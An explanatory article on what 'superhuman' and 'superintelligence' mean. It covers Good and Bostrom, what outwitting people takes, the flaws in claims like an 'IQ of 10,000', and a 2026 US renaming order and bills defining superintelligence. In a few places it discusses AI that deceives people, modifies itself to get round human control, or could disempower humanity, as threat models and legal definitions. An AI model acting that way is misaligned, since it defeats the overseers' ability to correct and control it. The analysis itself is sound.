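# Superhuman Intelligence: What the Phrase Claims and What Outwitting Humans Would Take

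## What "superhuman" and "outwit" mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "superhuman" describes a machine that does some kind of mental work better than people do. Writers apply it both to a chess program that beats the world champion and to a hypothetical system that would exceed humans at nearly everything. They often add a second claim, that such a machine could outwit people and get its way against humans who would rather stop it, but either claim can be true without the other.

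Being better than people at a task is different from being able to outwit them. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it has never outwitted anyone. A swindler of ordinary ability can talk an experienced accountant into wiring money to the wrong account, even though the accountant knows far more about money and would score higher on any written test of the subject.

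### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The best-known early definition of a machine cleverer than people in general comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage sometimes omit this condition, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes it.

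Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the word most people now use, "superintelligence". His 2014 book, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), defines it as an intellect of any kind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), a lecture hostile to the book, points out that Bostrom concedes the definition is loose. Wilks also explains that the definition has to be broad because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess, and a calculator would otherwise count as superintelligent.

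The two definitions compare the machine with different humans. Good compared it with the cleverest individual at each activity. Bostrom's 2014 wording says only "humans", which could mean a typical person, a champion or a whole profession. His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was stricter. It required an intellect that far surpassed even the most capable people in nearly every field, and it counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. It also ruled out companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually everything.

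*AI as IA* (2025) reports that Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and it gives as examples Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. "Superhuman performance" is a less confusing name for what these programs have. It means doing better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. Such performance is common and often unremarkable. One of Bostrom's examples, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reproduce, is that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do.

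### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, a post from a 2014 reading group on his book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024) quotes at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a copy of a human brain running as software on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it would read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four years is about 35,000 hours, and a ten-thousandth of that is three and a half hours. The example works best for a thesis that requires only thought. Wilks objects that a fast mind would still have hands that moved at the usual rate. Nothing else outside the mind would speed up either, so a month-long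 experiment would still take a month.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, far outstrips that of any thinking system that exists today. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with so many inhabitants that 700,000 Newtons or Einsteins are alive at once if one appears per 10 billion people. A commenter in the reading group doubted that achievement would scale so easily with population. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while the modern world has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as 18th-century Vienna and has not produced a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blamed organisation, because a scientific community can read and absorb only so much of what its members write. Others in the thread replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.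 Nobody there had data to decide between the two explanations, but under either one, output grows more slowly than the number of people. The benefit of adding people also depends on the task. In an example from the reading-group post, one person thinking ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

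A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee thinking a thousand times faster presumably still could not prove theorems, and neither could a thousand chimpanzees. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to quantify because nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten.

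Bostrom holds that an intellect with any one of these advantages could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks finds this odd, because processors have become enormously faster and the extra speed did not by itself make AI any better; the improvements came from better theories and algorithms, and from greater capacity. But Bostrom's fast mind is a copy of a human mind, so it could do research, which a processor cannot. A copy of a good computer scientist with thousands of subjective years to work might well find those better algorithms. Wilks is more convincing in saying that speed alone cannot be enough, since fast calculating machines have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent.

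### What outwitting takes

Outwitting people means getting an outcome they would have prevented if they had understood in time what was happening. An armed robber does not outwit a shopkeeper, because the shopkeeper understands what is happening and hands over the money anyway. Accidents do not count either, because nothing is trying to bring about the outcome. A burst pipe that ruins a carpet has not outwitted the owner, even if the owner would have saved the carpet with an hour's warning. A salesman who persuades a customer to buy a car has not outwitted the customer if the customer would still have bought it knowing everything the salesman knows.

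Outwitting someone takes more than skill at a task. For example, a swindler might ring an accountant late on a Friday, pose as the finance director, and ask for an urgent payment to a new supplier.

The swindler needs a model of the opponent, meaning some idea of what the accountant believes, wants and is likely to do. The model does not have to be deep. It may be enough to know that accountants dislike holding up a director's deal and that people check less carefully at the end of the week.

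The plan also has to allow for the opponent's replies. The accountant may ask for an invoice, so the swindler has one ready. The accountant may instead offer to call back, so the swindler claims to be about to board a plane. Chess players reason the same way ("if I go here, they go there"), but they can work out every legal reply from the rules, while the swindler has no complete list of what the accountant might say.

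Outwitting someone also involves information that they lack. The swindler's fraud depends on the accountant not knowing who is calling. The missing information need not be secret, though. In chess, both players see the entire board, and the loser has usually failed to see where a sequence of moves leads.

Finally, the swindler needs means to act, which here are only a telephone and a bank account. The accountant supplies everything else, including the authority to make the payment. Much of what a swindler does is get other people to use powers they already have, so a machine might outwit humans without the robots or weapons that people often imagine it would need.

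A calculator has none of these four things. Current AI systems are harder to classify, and much depends on how their developers have set them up. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. When used as a chatbot, it replies in text to what a person types, and it affects the world mainly through what that person then does. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window in which typed commands control a computer directly). A developer who connects a frontier model to such tools has made an agent, which can send an email or run a program without anyone reading its output first. The chatbot and the agent may use the same model and be equally good at mathematics, but the agent has more ways to act.

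### Four questions to ask of any claim

A claim that a machine is superhuman is specific enough to check once we know whom the machine is supposed to outperform, at what, with what resources, and whether it faces an opponent.

A calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic, but a swindler can outwit people without being better than anybody. The meaning of a claim about AI can change a lot depending on which humans the system is compared with. A system that beats the median adult may lose to a specialist, and one that beats every specialist individually may lose to twenty of them working together for a month.

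"At what" is harder to specify. A calculator performs a short list of tasks, but a claim about general intelligence needs a much longer list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines definitions of human-level AI, points out that whoever makes the claim also picks the tasks. The paper adds that this does not make the result false, but it does limit how far anyone can generalise from it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue that no neutral list exists, because there are endlessly many goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them into a single scale. On their view, a machine may combine superhuman ability in one domain with surprising failures in the next. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes abandoning lists and measuring how quickly a system can adapt "to exceed humans at any task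 humans can do", though an examiner would still have to choose some tasks to measure that speed.

Resources include time, money, equipment and the number of attempts. If the accountant also has a calculator, the machine's advantage in arithmetic almost disappears, so it is superior only to people working unaided. Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, is a harder case. Wilks attributes the victory largely to the buzzer, which Watson could press without the delay of a nerve signal travelling from brain to arm. If that is right, much of what viewers took for superior knowledge was faster buzzing.

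*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) writes equal resources into its definition of superintelligence. The machine and a team of human experts attempt the same tasks on the same infrastructure and under the same price caps. For each family of tasks, an examiner then computes a margin:

*m* = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>H</sub>) / *σ*

Here *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>H</sub> are the average quality of the machine's work and of the experts' work, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The machine counts as ahead in that family if *m* reaches a threshold such as 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence. Among other conditions, a superintelligence has to be ahead in every family. The formula is good at ruling out luck, but it does not measure the size of the lead. If the machine leads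 by one point on average and the differences have a standard deviation of ten points, *m* is 1 with 100 tasks and 2 with 400. The same machine would therefore fail with 100 tasks and pass with 400. Passing is not enough to meet Bostrom's standard of "greatly exceeds".

The swindler's resources are mostly attempts, which makes them easy to overlook. Suppose one accountant in 200 falls for the call. A swindler who calls a thousand accountants will fool five on average, while the other 995 see through the trick. The swindler also chooses whom to call and when, while the accountant has to be careful on every call.

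That leaves the opponent, a person or system that adapts in order to stop the other side. The calculator has no opponent, and neither does the machine in most tests of AI, where the questions stay the same however well it does. An opponent looks for weak spots. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about how unevenly AI abilities are spread, even very capable systems will have some. They maintain that an odd failure does not by itself show a lack of general intelligence. That seems fair as a point about intelligence, but an opponent who can cause the same failure repeatedly can win by doing only that. The swindler is vulnerable in the same way. Once the accountant's firm requires staff to call the director back on a known number before paying any new supplier, the Friday call stops working, and the swindler has to think of something else.

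## An IQ of 10,000: numbers put on machine intelligence

In February 2017 Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told a trade show in Barcelona that a single computer chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Son gave the growth in computer ability as the reason SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm for $32 billion. An IQ (intelligence quotient) is a test score that compares a person with a sample of other people, and the average is 100.

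### Son's and Wang's figures

Reporters differed over how big a lead Son was predicting. Fortune (2017) compared the 10,000 with the average person's IQ of 100, a hundredfold difference. Pressman (2017) wrote in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* that the computer's IQ would be 1,000 times the average human's, which comes to 100,000. Son repeated the forecast in Riyadh that October, and IBTimes UK put the lead at "over 100 times" in *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000*. Son also told the Riyadh audience that at least some people would still have better imaginations than the machines.

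The forecast seems to have been based on comparing the number of transistors in a processor with the number of neurons in a brain. According to Total Telecom (2017), Son expected a processor to have more transistors by 2018 than a human brain has neurons, and 30 times more in 30 years. But a transistor is a switch, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of other neurons, so the two aren't equivalent. Even if they were, the comparison gives no reason to expect 30 times as many parts to produce a hundred times the IQ.

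In an October 2023 speech, according to a report carried by CNN, Son predicted that "artificial super intelligence" (ASI) would surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000 within 20 years. This is a much bigger claim than the IQ of 10,000 he predicted in 2017, since 10,000 times an IQ of 100 would be a million. Son also predicted that an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), would arrive within ten years and be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity put together. With eight billion people alive, this AGI would match 80 billion people. An ASI that matched only 10,000 people would be eight million times less intelligent than the AGI before it, so Son presumably meant that the ASI would surpass humanity as a whole by a factor of 10,000, or did not intend the two predictions to be compared numerically.

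Eight months later, Son had changed his figures again. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, a message to SoftBank's shareholders, Son (2024) wrote that AGI would be only as great as a human genius. He still predicted that ASI would be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans", but now expected it in about ten years. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reported the same forecast as an ASI 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person on the planet. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025) repeated the figure a year later. The multiple had stayed at 10,000 since 2023, although the comparison had variously been with an average person, humans in general and the most intelligent person alive.

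Son has recently been less attached to the 10,000 figure. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), he told shareholders only that ASI "will far surpass human intelligence". In October 2026 an interviewer from the investment firm Blackstone asked him about the figure. According to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview, he replied that AI would without question become a thousand times smarter, however one defined it.

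Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, used the same multiple a month later. After an Anthropic employee published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, written with the company's AI model, Claude, Wang warned on X that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). The number matters less here than in Son's forecasts. Wang's worry would be much the same if the multiple were ten, because it depends more on the AI surpassing humans "in every field".

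### How testers arrive at an IQ

IQ was originally a quotient. According to Macmillan's *Intelligent Thinking*, the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age (the age at which the average child does equally well on the test) by the child's real age and multiplying by 100. Lewis Terman of Stanford University adopted the formula for an American test in 1916. In an example from OpenEd Manitoba's *Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient*, an eight-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old has an IQ of 125. By the same formula, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would need a mental age of 1,000.

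The formula works badly even for ordinary adults, because people do not go on getting better at these tests throughout their lives. A 40-year-old who does as well as the average 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50. Most modern tests therefore use a person's position among people of the same age. The test maker first gives the questions to a norm sample, a group chosen to resemble the population, and records how many each person gets right. Anyone who takes the test later receives a score according to where they would have ranked in that sample. The test maker converts the rank into a position on a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

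IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Someone who does better than 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above the mean and has an IQ of 115. Someone who does better than about 98% is two above, with an IQ of 130.

Because an IQ score is a rank, the size of the sample limits how high it can meaningfully go. If a test maker recruits 2,000 people, the best of them is one in 2,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 149. If those people fall into ten age groups of 200, the best in each group is at only about 139. Scores above that are extrapolated from the shape of the curve. If all eight billion people alive took the test, the top scorer would probably be near 195, or 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. IBTimes UK mentions recorded human scores of 250 to 300, but no group of people has ever been large enough for such a score to have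 its modern meaning as a rank.

An IQ of 10,000 is (10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660 standard deviations above the mean. On the bell curve, about one person in 10<sup>94,592</sup> would score that high, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The curve doesn't describe any population that far from the mean, so the score doesn't refer to anything. No test could award it either, because a machine that answered every question correctly would receive only the test's maximum score, which is around 160 on the best-known tests for adults.

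### "Times smarter"

Even if psychologists agreed to give a machine an IQ of 10,000, the score would not mean that the machine was a hundred times as intelligent as the average person. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), a guide from a company that sells an intelligence test, explains that a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as someone with an IQ of 70, because a score of zero does not mean a total absence of intelligence. Similarly, a 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees.

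The hundred in "a hundred times" comes from the test makers' choice of scale. If they had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a machine 660 standard deviations above the mean would score 66,500 for the same answers, or 133 times the average. If they had chosen a mean of zero, its score could not be expressed as a multiple of the average.

RIOT IQ maintains that the step from 80 to 90 is the same difference in intelligence as the step from 110 to 120. The scoring method does not establish this, because the test maker made the steps equal by fitting ranks to a bell curve. Even if the steps did contain equal amounts of intelligence, "times smarter" would still require a ratio scale, one with a true zero, like those for length, weight and time.

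Particular skills often have such scales, though they can give conflicting answers. Imagine a doctor who reads 90% of scans correctly and a machine that reads 99.99% correctly. The machine is right only 1.11 times as often, but it makes a thousand times fewer mistakes. Both figures are accurate, but the second sounds more impressive. Anyone claiming that a machine is "1000x more capable in every field" would have to choose a measure for each field, including those, such as writing novels or running a country, where nobody has a suitable one.

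One of Son's claims uses a scale with a true zero. In the 2024 message he wrote that ASI could reduce traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level, which can be checked against police records. But that reduction would not follow from the machine being 10,000 times as intelligent, even if that phrase had a meaning, because the number of accidents would also depend on brakes, ice, the age of the cars on the road, and how many people let a machine drive.

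Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, also sees a gap between thinking and results. In his essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, he argues that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. "Nothing" is too strong, since physicists have sometimes made great advances by thinking harder about existing results, as Einstein did in 1905. Still, experiments take time and equipment, so many times more intelligence need not produce many times more discoveries.

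### Machines that sit IQ tests

Bostrom made a related point in *Superintelligence* with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose we learned that some future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. We would have no idea what it could actually do. We would not even know that it had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that were extraordinarily good at test questions and at little else. (Holly, the ship's computer in the British comedy *Red Dwarf*, claims an IQ of 6,000 and is hard to rely on for anything.)

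Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe had already described a program of roughly that kind in *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (2003). It was a third-year undergraduate project with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. Most of its marks came from two common types of question. When asked for a missing number or letter, it tried a series of likely patterns. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it would find the constant difference of three and answer 19. When asked for letters that would complete two or more words, it looked them up in its list. For question types it could not handle, Sanghi and Dowe credited it with the marks that random guessing would earn. On some tests its score beat the human average of 100. The program could not hold a conversation or play noughts and crosses, and Sanghi and Dowe had built it partly to show that IQ tests do not work for machines.

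Modern language models, by contrast, have no hand-written rules for number series, can do many other things, and score much higher. Maxim Lott, an American journalist, runs a website called Tracking AI that gives models an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing. In April 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 136, better than about 99% of people. On a second test, whose questions had never been online, it scored 116, better than about 86%.

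The most likely reason for much of the 20-point gap is that the Norwegian puzzles are public, so a model trained on a large part of the internet may have seen them or discussions of their answers. The second test may also be harder for machines. Today's frontier models are far more capable than o3, but the Norwegian test is a poor way to measure the difference because its scale stops at 145, nine points above o3's score.

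Even a fair score on unseen questions would mean less for a machine than for a person. Psychologists value IQ tests because, in people, mental abilities tend to go together. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to remember long strings of digits and to see the pattern in a grid of shapes. Statisticians can summarise these correlations in one quantity, general intelligence or *g*. An examiner who has tested a few abilities can therefore make a reasonable guess about others.

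Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, defends *g* as a measure of differences between people but considers it "completely irrelevant to AI". He made the argument in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compares *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but nobody could learn from this how engines work, or design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating the rating. If superintelligence meant very high scores, Pinker adds, it would have been here since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any human.

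The correlations come from features that people share but machines may lack. Human brains have much the same design, and Pinker suggests that *g* probably reflects how well each one works overall. For example, a person usually learns a rare word by meeting it a few times and working out what it means, so knowing many rare words is some evidence of quick reasoning. A language model's training text may contain the same word in a hundred thousand sentences, so its vocabulary is evidence of extensive training rather than of quick reasoning.

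A machine's score still has some value, because abilities also tend to rise together across language models. A bigger model with more training usually improves at many tasks at once. But researchers have to test machines to learn which abilities go together in them, and cannot assume the pattern is the same as in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that, at best, these puzzles correlate with other abilities "in one species".

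### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Kelly's objection would apply even to a test that avoided the problems with IQ, because he denies that intelligence is a single quantity. In his view it is many kinds of thinking, and "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If intelligence were a single quantity, he argues, zoologists should be able to rank eight animals he names, including a squirrel, an octopus and a parrot, from least to most intelligent. Nobody has a scientific way to do this. The squirrel remembers where it has put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is poor at much else.

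Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar view by arguing that no weighting of tasks is neutral. A system might score 3.56 under one weighting and get a very different number under another that is about as plausible. They apply this argument to the idea of an "intelligence explosion". A graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs intelligence on its vertical axis, and without an agreed order from less to more intelligence, the graph shows the growth of something else.

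They call the uneven mix of abilities they expect in AI "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar" human kind. Even within a single subject, a system may combine an insight beyond any human with a mistake that few humans would make. A very high IQ suggests the opposite. Anyone who hears that a colleague has an IQ of 160 will expect competence at most intellectual work and be surprised by a blunder in simple arithmetic. Neither reaction would be justified with a strange intelligence.

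These arguments rule out "10,000 times smarter", but "smarter than humans" can still be meaningful. In a decathlon, whether a fast runner beats a strong thrower can depend on the points table, but an athlete who wins all ten events wins under any table. Similarly, a machine that did better than the best humans at every kind of mental work would be smarter than humans however we weighted the tasks. Bostrom's definition, which requires a large lead in virtually all domains, is close to this kind of claim, as is Wang's phrase "in every field" without the "1000x".

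Kelly predicts that no single entity will do everything better than we do, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a general-purpose mind cannot match specialised ones. He can predict this only because "better at everything" has a meaning. The prediction also looks less safe than it did in 2017, when the leading AI systems mostly did one job each. Trade-offs still exist, but a single frontier model now competently writes software, translates between languages and proves theorems.

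Pinker's version of the objection is harder to answer this way. He accepts that people could define superintelligence and would recognise it if they met it, but says the same of Superman. Various machines can have flight, X-ray vision or great strength, but no single physiology called "superpower" provides them all, and no amount of steroids will produce it. Pinker thinks progress comes from solving particular problems, each of which may be very hard. His example was driving, where he thought machines were still years and perhaps decades from surpassing people despite huge investment.

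Aaronson replies that this confuses whether an idea is coherent with whether it is physically possible. A perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that physics rules out, but nothing in physics obviously rules out a mind as far beyond John von Neumann, one of the quickest mathematicians of the 20th century, as he was beyond an average person. The width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy limited the size of human brains, and evolution never selected for skill at algebraic number theory, so it would be a coincidence if human brains were close to the best possible. As for bundling many abilities together, Aaronson imagines a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult calculations, and asks why one machine should do all of those. The sceptic would have been right that each was hard to achieve, but computers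 now do them all.

Events have favoured Aaronson on driving. He thought the best driverless cars were already nearly as safe as human drivers, and companies now run them as taxis in several American cities. That supports his view of the timescale more than his view of intelligence, since engineers built those cars specifically to drive, much as Pinker said they would have to. Aaronson's comparison with von Neumann also implies a far lower IQ than the figures in circulation for machines. If von Neumann had an IQ of 195, the highest expected among eight billion people, a machine as far above him as he was above the average of 100 would have an IQ of 290.

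## The US order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", and the bills that define it

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name applies to everything that US law already classed as AI, regardless of capability, including programs that are worse than people at almost everything. Two bills in Congress use "artificial superintelligence" for something much narrower, and one of them would make building it a crime.

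### The renaming order

Trump had introduced the name a week earlier in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He complained that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), after a summit with technology executives. The executives signed a separate accord (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

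The order itself gives a different reason. It describes today's technologies as going far beyond what people envisioned when they first used the term "artificial intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. Stanciuc traces the name to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who used it in a 1955 proposal for a Dartmouth College research workshop. But what McCarthy and his co-authors envisioned was already ambitious. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and they hoped to make significant progress in one summer.

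Trump complained that "artificial" sounds fake, but the word can also mean made by people. Artificial flowers are fake, while artificial light is real light. The name "artificial intelligence" can be read in either sense.

The motive may have been mostly political. The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), an AFP report, describes the new name as an attempt to put a positive spin on AI while Americans worry about its safety and resent the spread of data centres. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House regarded anyone who still used the old term as "THE ENEMY", but he did not say what would happen to them.

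The order defines SI using US law's existing definition of AI, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. This covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of goals that people have set. A second sentence, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, describes such systems as taking in information about their surroundings, turning it into models automatically, and using the models to work out options. Neither sentence sets a minimum standard of performance, so a program that recommends films poorly is still AI under the law and SI under the order.

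The order has little legal effect beyond the name. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that agencies must use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows. The old term remains in existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants.

The White House intended the borrowed definition to be temporary. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of SI for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statute's definition of AI. The 60 days ended on 28 November. No draft appears to have been published by early December, although Kratsios may have submitted one privately. On 6 December, Giella still described the borrowed definition as current.

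Kratsios has an awkward choice about how much ability the new definition should require. If it requires a high level, agencies will need another name for less capable AI, because they have just given up "AI". If it requires no particular level, "super" will add nothing to the meaning of "intelligence".

### Who says "Super Intelligence"

Giella found that officials had mostly complied by December, though unevenly. The State Department describes Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same web page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including AXIS (AI-extended Interfacial Separations). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's voluntary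 AI standards, has said that it is still updating its communications.

On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one requiring state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government used. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly the term's older meaning.

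The disagreement creates work for companies that have to follow AI rules. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, Dickey describes a terminology problem for these companies' compliance programmes. State laws, international standards and most company policies still say "AI". A firm that sells software to both the federal government and California may now have to describe the same product in two ways.

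The order's definition causes a bigger problem in debates over whether to allow superintelligence at all. Anyone who read a proposed ban with that definition in mind would think Congress was considering a ban on AI that recommends films.

### Two definitions in Congress

Exactly a year before Trump's order, the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Their bill defines AI in nearly the same words as existing law. It then has a separate definition of "artificial superintelligence", which applies only to AI that has three characteristics or that someone could easily modify to have them:

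- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than ban such a system. The programme would partly serve to help Congress judge whether AI was approaching superintelligence and what to do if it was. The options could include nationalisation. Developers would have to take part if they had trained a system using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, and those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers can count operations, so they would know whether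 these duties applied without anyone having to decide whether a system was superintelligent.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, want to ban artificial superintelligence. Their bill aims to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office on 3 September 2026. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. Anyone who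 tried to get round the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty".

The first alternative closely resembles the second characteristic in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and both use the phrase "match or exceed". But the summary refers to "a broad range" of domains or tasks instead of "most", and does not require the system to act autonomously or threaten human control. "A broad range" could be a dozen domains out of hundreds, while "most" means more than half, at least if someone can list the domains.

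The bills also differ on whether a superintelligence must be both better than people and able to outwit them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires both, so a brilliant system that people can reliably control is not a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill requires only one, so a machine that can outwit people could count as superintelligent without being better than them at most things.

The version that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September would also, according to Roll Call, ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. If the bill applied the last two without qualification, they would cover much ordinary software. For example, poker programs bluff, and a film recommender that retrains nightly on what people have just watched is, in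 a sense, modifying its own functions.

### A film recommender, a chess program and a frontier model

The definitions give very different results for existing systems. Suppose an official has to classify a streaming service's film recommender, a chess program that can beat the world champion, and a current frontier model.

| System | Renaming order | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Sanders-Casar bill, main definitions |
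|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | No | No |
| Frontier model | Yes | Arguable | Yes, if "human" means an ordinary adult |

All three are "Super Intelligence" under the order. The recommender makes recommendations, which the statute explicitly mentions. The chess program pursues a goal that people gave it by making decisions that affect a virtual environment, the board. Old chess programs with hand-written rules for judging a position are somewhat doubtful cases, because the statute describes systems that build models automatically. A program that learned from millions of its own games clearly qualifies, as does a frontier model.

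The recommender and the chess program fail both bills' definitions. The chess program fails because it is superhuman at only one task, which is neither "most" nor "a broad range". It also cannot affect anything except the game.

The frontier model is hard to classify. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the official would first ask whether it can work autonomously for a long time. A chatbot cannot, but a developer can turn the same model into an agent, and the bill includes systems that people could "easily" modify. A computer with an internet connection seems to be an "open-ended environment", though people could disagree.

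The official would then have to compare the model with humans without knowing which humans the bill refers to. A frontier model will do better than most adults at translating a letter, explaining a tax form, writing a short program and summarising a medical paper, but it will not reliably do better than a professional translator, an accountant, a programmer and a doctor working in their own fields. Whether the model met the bill's definition would depend on which comparison the official chose.

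The third characteristic has one part that is easy to meet and one that is hard. The AI only has to enable software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" get round control. A model that can write and run code might well meet that requirement, even if it had never attempted such a change. But the change must also pose unprecedented risks to humanity, and an official who took those words seriously would want strong evidence. The table therefore gives the answer as "arguable".

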